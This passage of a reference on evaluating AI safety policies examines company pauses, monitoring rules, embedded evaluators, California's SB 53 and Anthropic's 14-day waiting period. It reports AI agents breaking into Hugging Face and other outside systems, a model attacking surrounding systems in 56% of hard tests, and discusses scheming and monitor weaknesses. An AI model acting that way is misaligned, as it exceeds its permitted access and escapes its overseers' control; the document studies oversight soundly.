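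The bigger weakness is that no decision depended on the 90-day report. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations and wrote that it had "yet to develop" the safeguards it needed for a general release (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). One week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone and stated that its safeguards were now robust enough.

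These statements do not necessarily contradict each other. The June safeguards were deliberately blunt and sent most biology requests to a weaker model, while Anthropic had hoped for something more precise. Anthropic also gave evidence for its decision, including more than 1,000 hours of outside testing that found no universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. But in April Anthropic had made strong safeguards the condition for release without specifying a test for them. It met its reporting date, then released the model 27 days before the 90 days were up, deciding at the time what the condition meant.

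### OpenAI's pause and its restart

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes this as the first time safety concerns had led the company to pause any of its AI development. OpenAI used the time to tighten its research systems and extend its monitoring.

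OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company would first use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". OpenAI did not specify how it would measure alignment or what score would be enough. TechSpot noted that the company had not said when the slowdown began or when its normal pace would return.

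The large run restarted on 28 August, ten days after that announcement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that new safety and security requirements were in place by then. It also reports encouraging tests of Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release. When researchers gave an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, it tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But the paused run was for future versions of Astra, and outsiders could not have known beforehand whether this result would be good enough to restart it. If Astra had attacked in 5% of tests, OpenAI could have either restarted the run or kept it paused without breaking its word.

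OpenAI's conditions for resuming smaller jobs were better, because an engineer can check whether a job is properly cut off from the internet more easily than whether there is "more evidence of alignment". After the break-in, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, and reviewed each one before letting it resume. Many jobs involving Astra had to wait until staff moved them to systems that met the new security standard.

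The company also adopted a time-limited stopping rule. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags something worrying. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This should prevent a repeat of the earlier OpenAI case in which an agent kept running for hours after a person began reviewing it.

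The first 30 minutes start when the monitoring system flags a concern, so a system that takes a day to detect a problem could still meet the target. OpenAI could also publish the time from the start of the activity to the pause, and how often alerts are false. If nearly all alerts are false, tired staff will be tempted to dismiss the next one too quickly.

### Twenty per cent over four years

A promise with a long deadline and no interim reviews can be almost impossible to check. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date.

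Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing several people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more. The company had also not settled how to calculate the share, for example whether the team should get a quarter of the total each year.

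In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company", which is a different promise. The monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors. It could count as a safety effort even if none of that computing power went to the research the 2023 team was meant to do.

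The original pledge runs until July 2027, so nobody can yet call it broken for missing its deadline. It was also smaller than it sounded, because it promised 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of what it had at the start is about 0.7% of what it has three years later. OpenAI could have avoided most of the argument by promising to publish every six months how many chip-hours the team had requested and received. Outsiders would then have seen a shortfall by January 2024, while the team still existed.

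### Setting a date when models keep changing

A company can base its review date on how long the evidence will take to collect. Telling an incident rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 4,700 tasks in each group, as calculated earlier. If 1,000 suitable tasks a week go into each group, the trial will take five weeks, and the company might add two for checking and writing up. A review after seven weeks is realistic even if a new model arrives every two months. Telling 0.1% from 0.05% would take 47 weeks at the same pace, by which time the company may have replaced the model five times.

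For the slower question, the company can keep the trial going through model changes if it randomises separately for each model. It then compares monitored and unmonitored tasks on the same model and combines the results across models. This tests whether the monitor works across a series of models, which is often what the company wants to know. The combined result can mislead if the monitor worked well on the first three models and fails on the fourth, so the company should also report each model's results separately, though these will be much less certain.

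Some reviews shouldn't wait for their scheduled date. An event-triggered review starts when something specified happens, such as a serious incident or the arrival of a new model that can do what the old one could not. OpenAI used one in August 2026, when preliminary tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest category of danger in cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened its controls then and confirmed the classification on 1 September. Waiting for confirmation would have delayed the stricter controls by more than three weeks.

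If a policy doesn't clearly define what triggers a duty, it is hard to tell whether the duty applies. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of risks when it deploys certain models publicly, and within 30 days for some that it uses only internally. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that the company probably missed the first duty. A small group of outside customers had used the model before Anthropic published its risk update on 7 April, and the post argues that this early access might count as public deployment. It makes a more tentative case that Anthropic missed the 30-day duty. A sentence in the policy stating whether early access for customers counts as public deployment would have settled the main question.

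Companies also control many of the events that trigger a review. A company can call a new model a minor update, or decide that an incident wasn't serious, so a fixed date is a useful backstop. The ban on internet access could combine the two: "We will review the ban on 30 June, or within 14 days of giving agents a new model or finding that one has reached an outside system, whichever comes first. An early review does not cancel the one in June. If we have not published a decision by 14 July, the ban stays in force and we will start no new trials of agents with internet access." The last sentence gives the people who want the agents online a reason to avoid delay, and they are probably the ones best placed to get the review finished.

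## Who evaluates the policy and who acts on the result

The sample rule for the internet ban specifies when the review will happen but not who will do it. Testing a policy involves four jobs, and an AI company that tests its own policy usually does all four.

| Job | For the ban on internet access | What can go wrong if the company does it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the policy and its test | Choosing which agents to keep offline and what to compare them with | The company picks a test that the ban can hardly fail. |
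| Collecting the data | Counting breakouts and delayed security fixes | Staff record doubtful cases in whichever way suits them. |
| Judging the result | Saying whether the ban worked | The judge reports to the person who proposed the ban. |
| Deciding what follows | Keeping, changing or ending the ban | Managers ignore a clear result or ask for another study. |

The company can't hand over all four jobs to outsiders. Its engineers know which safeguards are feasible, most of the data are in its own logs, and it is responsible for the decision. Judging the result is the easiest job to give to an outsider. A conflict of interest also does the most damage there, because a manager who has vouched for a policy has a reason to find that it worked, as Campbell's trapped administrators did.

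An outside evaluator can still be biased toward a company that chooses and pays them. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported a trial of a different system in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2013. For about half of 473 plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. AI evaluators often need access more than they need fees, so a company that can refuse them future access has similar influence over them.

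### Policy trials in China

Even an independent evaluator can reach the wrong conclusion if the people running a trial make it unusually likely to succeed. China's central government often tries a policy in a few places before deciding whether to extend it nationwide. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to identify 633 of these experiments between 1980 and 2020.

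The commission that coordinates many of the trials says the sites should be "fairly representative", but in 80.7% of the experiments they were richer on average than the places that didn't take part. The simpler experiments were, if anything, slightly more skewed, which suggests that richer places weren't chosen just because they are better at running complicated trials.

Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the skew to political incentives. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment had a 22.3% higher chance of promotion, while those in failed experiments had no such advantage. Leaders with more to gain from a promotion brought more experiments to their areas. Ministries also assigned 28.8% more experiments to provinces where their minister had previously worked. Sites were more representative when the central government assigned them than when local governments could volunteer.

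Local officials also tried harder during the trials. They spent about 5% more on the policy area being tested, and the most ambitious spent even more. When a policy went national, places that had not been in the trial didn't increase their spending in the same way.

The central government doesn't seem to have fully accounted for any of this. Wang and Yang looked at windfalls from land sales that depended on a county's terrain and national interest rates, not on the policy being tried. If a windfall doubled a trial county's land revenue, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally. About 54% of the experiments led to a national policy. The effect of these policies on local economic growth was 74% smaller outside the trial sites. Most failed experiments stopped expanding, and the government explicitly cancelled few of them.

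One reform gave counties more control over their budgets. The government first tried it mostly in rich counties. It helped richer counties and harmed poorer ones, and Wang and Yang estimate that it would have had no net effect nationwide. Later rounds included many poorer counties, and the government never extended the reform to the whole country.

The study is strong evidence that a government can run hundreds of trials and still learn less from them than it thinks. But growth is a crude measure of policies with many different aims, and the study doesn't show that China would have done better without experiments.

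### Starting with the keenest team

An AI company can easily make the same mistake by trying a new safeguard on the team that volunteers for it. Suppose the safeguard makes AI agents wait for a person's approval before they change important files. The volunteers already care about security, and their manager, who wants the trial to succeed, assigns two engineers to answer requests within minutes. Unauthorised changes fall by 40%. If the effect shrank elsewhere as much as it did in China, other teams would see a fall of only about 10%. The true figure could be quite different, but the company can't learn it from this trial.

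The company should choose teams at random, including reluctant ones, and give them only the staff that every team will have later. It should also reward managers for running a trial well, whatever the result. If only volunteers will take part, the company can still randomise among them, but it will learn only how the safeguard works for willing teams.

### What American cities did with their results

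Organisations can also run a sound trial and then ignore the result. Between 2015 and 2019, the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public services, helped 30 American cities run 73 randomised trials. The cities tested new versions of letters, emails and similar messages, such as a simpler request to pay an overdue traffic fine. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, later contacted every department involved and found that the cities had adopted the new wording after 27% of the trials.

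| Type of trial | Share in which the city adopted the new wording |
|---|---|
| The new wording did worse | 25% |
| It did better, but not significantly | 25% |
| It did significantly better | 30% |
| The city had already been sending a similar message | 67% (14 of 21) |
| The trial introduced a new message | 12% (6 of 52) |

The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a change. They adopted 38% of the changes with the largest effects and 17% of those with the smallest, but that gap could be due to chance. By far the best predictor of adoption was whether the city had been sending a similar message before the trial. Researchers and staff of behavioural teams had expected this to make a difference of 11 percentage points, but the actual difference was 55.

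DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason is organisational inertia. If a letter already goes out every month, somebody only has to change the words. But if researchers set up a new letter for a trial, nobody has the job of sending it after the researchers leave. The cities that dropped the new messages generally sent nothing in their place. The gap also appears between trials in the same city, so it can't be explained only by some cities being better run. Adoption was somewhat more common if the city employee who had worked on the trial was still there (33%, compared with 19%).

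City staff said that priority from senior decision-makers was a key factor in helping them adopt successful changes, and that stronger evidence was among the least helpful. Using every effective message would have improved the targeted outcomes by an average of 2.70 percentage points, but the cities achieved only about 0.89 because they left some effective messages unused.

These were cheap changes to letters, and a safeguard that slows engineers down would probably meet more resistance. An AI company can make adoption more likely by building the trial into something it already does. If it tests an approval step inside its existing code-review software, keeping the step may only require leaving a setting on. A weekly safety meeting that the researchers organise will probably end when they move to another project.

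The company should also name an owner with the authority and budget to change the routine before the trial starts. Otherwise the company may never apply the findings in routine practice, as happened with OpenAI's work on sycophancy before the GPT-4o update.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to test AI models mostly through external interfaces, often just before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. The tests also reveal little about how a company behaves, such as whether its monitors cover every model in use. That is a serious gap when evaluating a policy, because a policy is a set of actions the company takes.

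*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI that month, and by late November both companies had begun acting on these pledges.

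| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff |
| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings | Apollo publishes two reports, and OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

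The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has the power to redact. Both reports can be true, but a company may not need a veto if it can remove enough of the evidence.

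OpenAI's terms are narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the access falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This prevents one employee's mistake from being reported as fact. But if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week and the logs don't show it, OpenAI can keep that out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

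Some assessors are more independent than others. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and other experts, asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the company they evaluate and take no payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. It also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, although Accenture has partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to bring Claude to its business clients. At OpenAI, the assessor Goodfire will write mainly for the company's own researchers. That work may well be useful, but it is closer to consulting than to independent evaluation.

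Outside scrutiny has already led to some corrections. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw five passages that the public version left out and received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). METR (2026) then said it expected Anthropic to change the public report as its updated review anticipated. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new weaknesses. However, correcting a report is easier than changing a policy, and a company still has to fix the weaknesses that reviewers find.

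Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, and even they can fail to get problems fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its review that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

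### Checking claims or producing evidence

Embedded evaluators also need to decide what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer, and publish the results. Apollo is mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they didn't intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

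1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, the company would detect it.

An evaluator can refute the third claim with a single example but can't easily confirm it. Suppose the company has logs of a million sessions and the evaluator checks 3,000 at random without finding an attempt. By the calculation used earlier for clean records, the full set could still contain about 1,000 attempts. The third claim also depends on the fourth, because an evaluator who reads the model's reasoning will miss any attempt that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

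In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for this kind of checking. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. She would rather outside investigators form their own hypotheses, look for evidence in many ways, and publish as much of it as possible.

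She gives three reasons for publishing the evidence as well as the verdict. Competitors could copy safety methods that work, which they now struggle to do because sharing details privately is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so a company would gain less from choosing a friendly one.

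Cotra is right about broad claims such as "our models are under control". But a company that has preregistered a trial has made a narrow claim, which suits Apollo's approach. An evaluator can check whether a monitor cut unauthorised actions by the promised 30%. Cotra's approach is better for finding problems that the company didn't think to make a claim about, such as engineers turning the monitor off. An evaluator with enough time should use both approaches, starting with the claim because the company has already said what would count as failure.

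Access and openness don't make up for poor methods. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's GPT-2 report and is now head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests also matter, EconoTimes reports. Hugging Face has an interest in the question because it is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

### What companies have reason to keep secret

Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both are good reasons, similar to those for keeping a trial plan secret. Customers' conversations also need protection. Cotra accepts that investigators will have to leave some things out, and METR did not publish its prompts or code when it reported on the Hugging Face break-in.

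A trial's main result usually reveals much less. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how a monitor works from reading that it "cut unauthorised actions by 12%". Attackers may learn that the monitor is weak, which justifies briefly delaying publication while the company improves it. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.

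Readers also need to know whether the withheld material matters to the conclusions. In early 2026, four companies took part in a METR exercise on the risks from AI agents inside AI companies. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, though METR says they had no editorial control. A company with this power could still release only the favorable evidence. To guard against this, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Any company that gives an evaluator access could allow such a statement, because it reveals no confidential information.

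### California's reporting law

So far, companies have mostly set these terms themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has imposed some legal duties since January 2026. The largest developers must publish a frontier safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law also protects whistleblowers.

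*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's law as relying on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving the government the means to check their claims. Much depends on choices the law leaves open, such as how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

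SB 53 gives outsiders some evidence about a company's risks and a written standard for judging its conduct. But it doesn't require an independent audit or any comparison showing that a safeguard works, so a company could comply fully for years without learning whether its monitor prevents anything.

Even writing about this law involves conflicts of interest, because few people know the subject well. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the state office that receives the incident reports. The report discloses all three moves.

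### The least an evaluator needs

A company that wants others to believe the result of a policy trial should agree to three things before the trial begins.

The evaluator needs the underlying data, not a summary. For a randomised trial, this includes the list of who was assigned to which group, the records for both groups, and every case the company excluded. The evaluator should also be able to question staff and draw its own samples from the logs.

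The evaluator needs the right to publish null and adverse results without the company's approval. OpenAI's partners on GPT-2 did not have this right. Null results are particularly likely to go unpublished, because there is no scandal to report and the company may prefer to move on. Fixing a publication date that applies whatever the evaluator finds makes a missing report easy to notice.

Finally, the company should publish a written response by a set date, stating which findings it accepts, what it will change, who will make the changes and by when. Existing proposals focus less on this response than on evaluators' access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns, and Apollo warns that evaluations may achieve little if they don't influence decisions. None of the five conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's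 letter requires a company to respond to the findings.

For the ban on internet access, the company could add: "The evaluator will receive the records of all agents in the trial by 7 June and publish its report on 30 June, whatever it finds. We may remove customer data and any details that would help an attacker, and the evaluator may say how much these removals affect its conclusions. By 14 July the head of security will publish our decision and a reply to each finding."

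METR and Apollo have few staff and more urgent work, so they don't need to evaluate every trial. For a minor change to a warning message, a company could use an internal audit team that reports to the board and had no part in designing the warning. The company can reject an evaluator's advice, since the evaluator may be wrong or may not know what a change would cost. But it should have to give its reasons in writing so the next evaluator can check them.

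## Anthropic's 14-day waiting period as a worked example

Anthropic's waiting period is a good policy to test in a full trial because it has only just begun and METR already has staff inside the company who could evaluate it. Under the commitment, as Häggström quotes it, Anthropic will not use any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" for research on future models' capabilities during the first 14 days after training. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic can use the model for safety and security work immediately.

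The waiting period will apply to every new frontier model, so evidence about it can build up. The delay in pretraining until January, which Amodei announced in the same essay of 30 November 2026, will happen only once, so it is much harder to evaluate.

### Three reasons to wait

Anthropic could be trying to achieve any of three things with the wait, and each needs a different test.

One aim of the waiting period is to slow down AI research done by AI. If each model helps build a better one, progress could become too fast for people to follow. Amodei calls a waiting period "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

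Another purpose of the waiting period is to give testers time. In his September essay, Amodei argued for slower progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". On this view, the wait succeeds if Anthropic finds dangerous behaviour in a model before that model starts writing its successor's training code.

The wait could also be practice for a legally required one. Amodei wants legislators to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen. He also hopes to formalise Anthropic's own steps over time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A fixed number of days is predictable, but outsiders can verify the wait only if they know when it starts and what the company may not do during it.

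### How much time 14 days buys

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has estimated how far a waiting period would slow things down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays:

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
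| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock used the same group's model and got similar results for superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days.

The delays are modest because research continues with the previous model during the wait. If researchers using that model work at 80% of the speed they would reach with the new one, in 14 days they do work that would have taken 11.2 days with the new model. Each wait therefore delays them by 2.8 days, or about 17 days over six models. At 50% of the speed, each wait would delay them by 7 days, or 42 days over six models.

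In these estimates, Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, and that the 14-day wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. If Anthropic exempted small updates, the effect would shrink.

The date that the wait would push back is also very uncertain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts full automation of AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The forecast is based partly on METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the same model but assumes that AI gets better only slowly at judging whether a promising research result will hold up in real use. That one change moved the automation of most white-collar work from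 June 2027 to February 2029. Nobody will be able to detect a four-week delay from when such systems arrive, because the forecasts differ by 20 months.

In a simpler calculation, Häggström supposed that Anthropic would go through six more generations of models before it could no longer stop its AI, and that research would halt completely during each wait. Even then, the policy would delay that point by only 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks a company that might be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait alone.

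Häggström's 84 days are a fair upper limit if there are six models, as he assumes, and he is right that the policy is small for the danger Amodei describes. But no waiting period can show whether Anthropic should go further alone. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argues that stopping would be a bad bet for a company that saw an 80% chance of things going well if it moved quickly, and only 60% if a rival did. Häggström would presumably reply that a 20% chance of catastrophe is a reason for everybody to stop. Still, even a wait that is much too short can show whether a longer one would work, and Lifland, who also wants more, sees value in the practice.

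### The six-week delay in pretraining

Anthropic had paused some of its AI work earlier in 2026 after its models broke into outside systems, and had resumed most of it under new safeguards by September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Amodei says no incident prompted the November delay, which was meant to give the company time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights.

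Amodei and the AI Futures Project judge the size of the delay very differently. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's view that six weeks is substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's modelling, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both can be right, because Anthropic may lose six weeks of its lead in pretraining while its researchers keep improving their methods, which would make the run better when it begins.

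It is also unclear what Anthropic would have done without the delay. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Parekh reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more. That sacrifice makes a purely cosmetic delay less likely, but it doesn't show what the original start date was. Anthropic could settle the question by letting METR see its training schedule from before the decision and how it used the chips it had reserved.

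Amodei also says the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, The Straits Times reports. Anthropic's own models found many of these issues, so better search tools may account for part of the total. Some of the fixes would have happened without the delay. The total also counts a trivial misconfiguration the same as a flaw that would let someone steal a model.

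For outsiders to judge the January decision, Anthropic would need to choose a test beforehand. For example, it could promise to start pretraining only if an outside team with an ordinary employee's access spends two weeks trying to copy a dummy set of weights and fails. If the team succeeded, the delay would continue until another team had tried.

### When the clock starts

It isn't obvious when training ends. After pretraining, a company trains the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, and saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Read literally, a waiting period that begins "after training" doesn't stop researchers from using a checkpoint saved the day before training ended, although Anthropic presumably intends to prevent that. A model can also become dangerous well before training ends, as Apollo Research points out about the behaviour behind the Hugging Face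 break-in.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026, LessWrong) proposes a waiting period that a company can't easily adjust. The company files a checkpoint's hash with an auditor and may use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed. Like a sealed plan, the hash stops the company from later swapping in a different version. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. It would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. The auditor could release one named checkpoint early for a specific emergency.

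This proposal is stricter than Anthropic's because it blocks nearly all internal use, not just capability research. It still lets the company continue training the checkpoint. annawang considered blocking that too, but decided that developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Patel (2026) proposes barring a model from building its successor until the public has used it for 90 days. He argues that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model, it should trust them even less when the model is building the next one. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, similarly wants companies to use only publicly released models in their own AI research.

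Under Patel's rule, Anthropic's pause on general releases would keep its new models out of capability research indefinitely, because their 90 days would never begin. Under the two current policies, the company can use a model in its own research after two weeks, while the public waits for months. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release without also delaying development and internal use.

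Patel's argument is strong if the danger comes from the model itself, but weaker if it comes from users, since a model that would help a terrorist make a weapon might be safe in the hands of Anthropic's engineers. Starting the clock at release also exposes the public to the model to learn about it. For a trial of the 14-day wait, it would be better to start the clock when a hash is filed, because that fixes the date without requiring a release.

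### How many problems two weeks can catch

Software engineers often release a change in steps and wait between them. Brooker (2022) explains that this works only if problems tend to show up during the wait and someone is looking for them.

Suppose that testers are equally likely to find any remaining problem on any given day. Discovery times then follow an exponential distribution. If testers find half of all problems within m days, the share they find by day t is:

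share found = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

If the median is 30 days, a 14-day wait catches 28% of problems, a 60-day wait 75% and a 90-day wait 87.5%. The 30-day median is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it.

| Median time to discovery | Found in 14 days | In 28 days | In 60 days | In 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 62% | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 30 days | 28% | 48% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 90 days | 10% | 19% | 37% | 50% |

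Existing guidance suggests that 14 days is short. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. That is 28 calendar days, twice Anthropic's wait. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for about four weeks before its release in 2025 and spent three of them on active evaluation.

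The 14-day wait has some value even for problems Anthropic doesn't find in that time. A median time to discovery of 30 days means that problems go unnoticed for an average of 43 days. If Anthropic fixes each problem on discovery, the wait reduces the average time that a model with an unnoticed problem could be doing capability research from 43 days to 31.

Anthropic could estimate the median time to discovery by logging how many days after training each serious problem was found. But the log would omit problems nobody has found yet, so the estimate would be too low and the 14-day wait would look more effective than it is.

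| Log closes after | Problems found | Of these, found by day 14 | Share the wait seems to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 19 | 11 | 58% |
| 60 days | 30 | 11 | 37% |
| 90 days | 35 | 11 | 31% |
| Never | 40 | 11 | 28% |

An evaluator can partly correct for this by looking at how quickly discoveries tail off. In this example, testers find 20 problems in the first 30 days, 10 in the next 30 and 5 in the 30 after that. This halving suggests a median of 30 days and about 5 problems still to find. With a real model, the counts will be smaller and messier. If testers find three problems in the first month and three in the second, the evaluator can't tell whether discoveries are tailing off.

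The correction also fails if some problems are much harder to find than the rest. If the model had 10 more problems that no current test could reveal, the log would look the same, but the wait would have caught 11 of 50, or 22%. This is a realistic worry, since one of Anthropic's own break-ins went unnoticed for months.

Changes in testing effort cause a different error. If Anthropic tripled its testing during the wait, and problems turned up in proportion to testing hours, testers would find 62% of the problems in 14 days instead of 28%. The extra testing would have produced that improvement with or without a wait. If most of the testers then moved on to other work, discoveries would fall after day 14, and the evaluator might conclude that few problems were left. Discoveries could also jump on day 15, when many more staff start using the model. The log therefore needs to record testing hours,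 as well as when and how each problem was found.

### A specimen protocol

The following protocol is this reference's proposal. Anthropic has not endorsed it, and someone with access to the company's records could probably choose better numbers. It starts with three definitions.

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Advances the frontier | Any checkpoint of the model scores at least 3 percentage points higher than the last model to complete its wait, on a fixed set of 2,000 research and programming tasks. If in doubt, Anthropic treats the model as covered. |
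| Start of the clock | The day Anthropic files the checkpoint's hash with the evaluator. Further training restarts the clock, unless the evaluator agrees that it only fixed a logged problem. At least five days must then remain for new tests. |
| Barred research | Any use meant to make a future model more capable, such as writing training code, running experiments, or producing, filtering or grading training data. Safety tests, alignment research and security work are exempt. Work that serves both purposes has to wait unless the evaluator approves it in writing. |

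The six parts of the experiment follow.

| Part | Specimen terms |
|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | Of the serious problems that Anthropic finds within 90 days of starting the clock, what share does it find in the first 14? |
| Comparison | Testers work the same number of hours each week until day 90, so their later discoveries show what a longer wait would have caught. After the wait, Anthropic assigns a sample of research tasks by lot to the new model or the previous one. |
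| Outcome measures | Serious problems, by day and by testing hours. Compliance breaches, meaning any barred use during the wait, deliberate or not. Research time lost, estimated from the tasks assigned by lot. |
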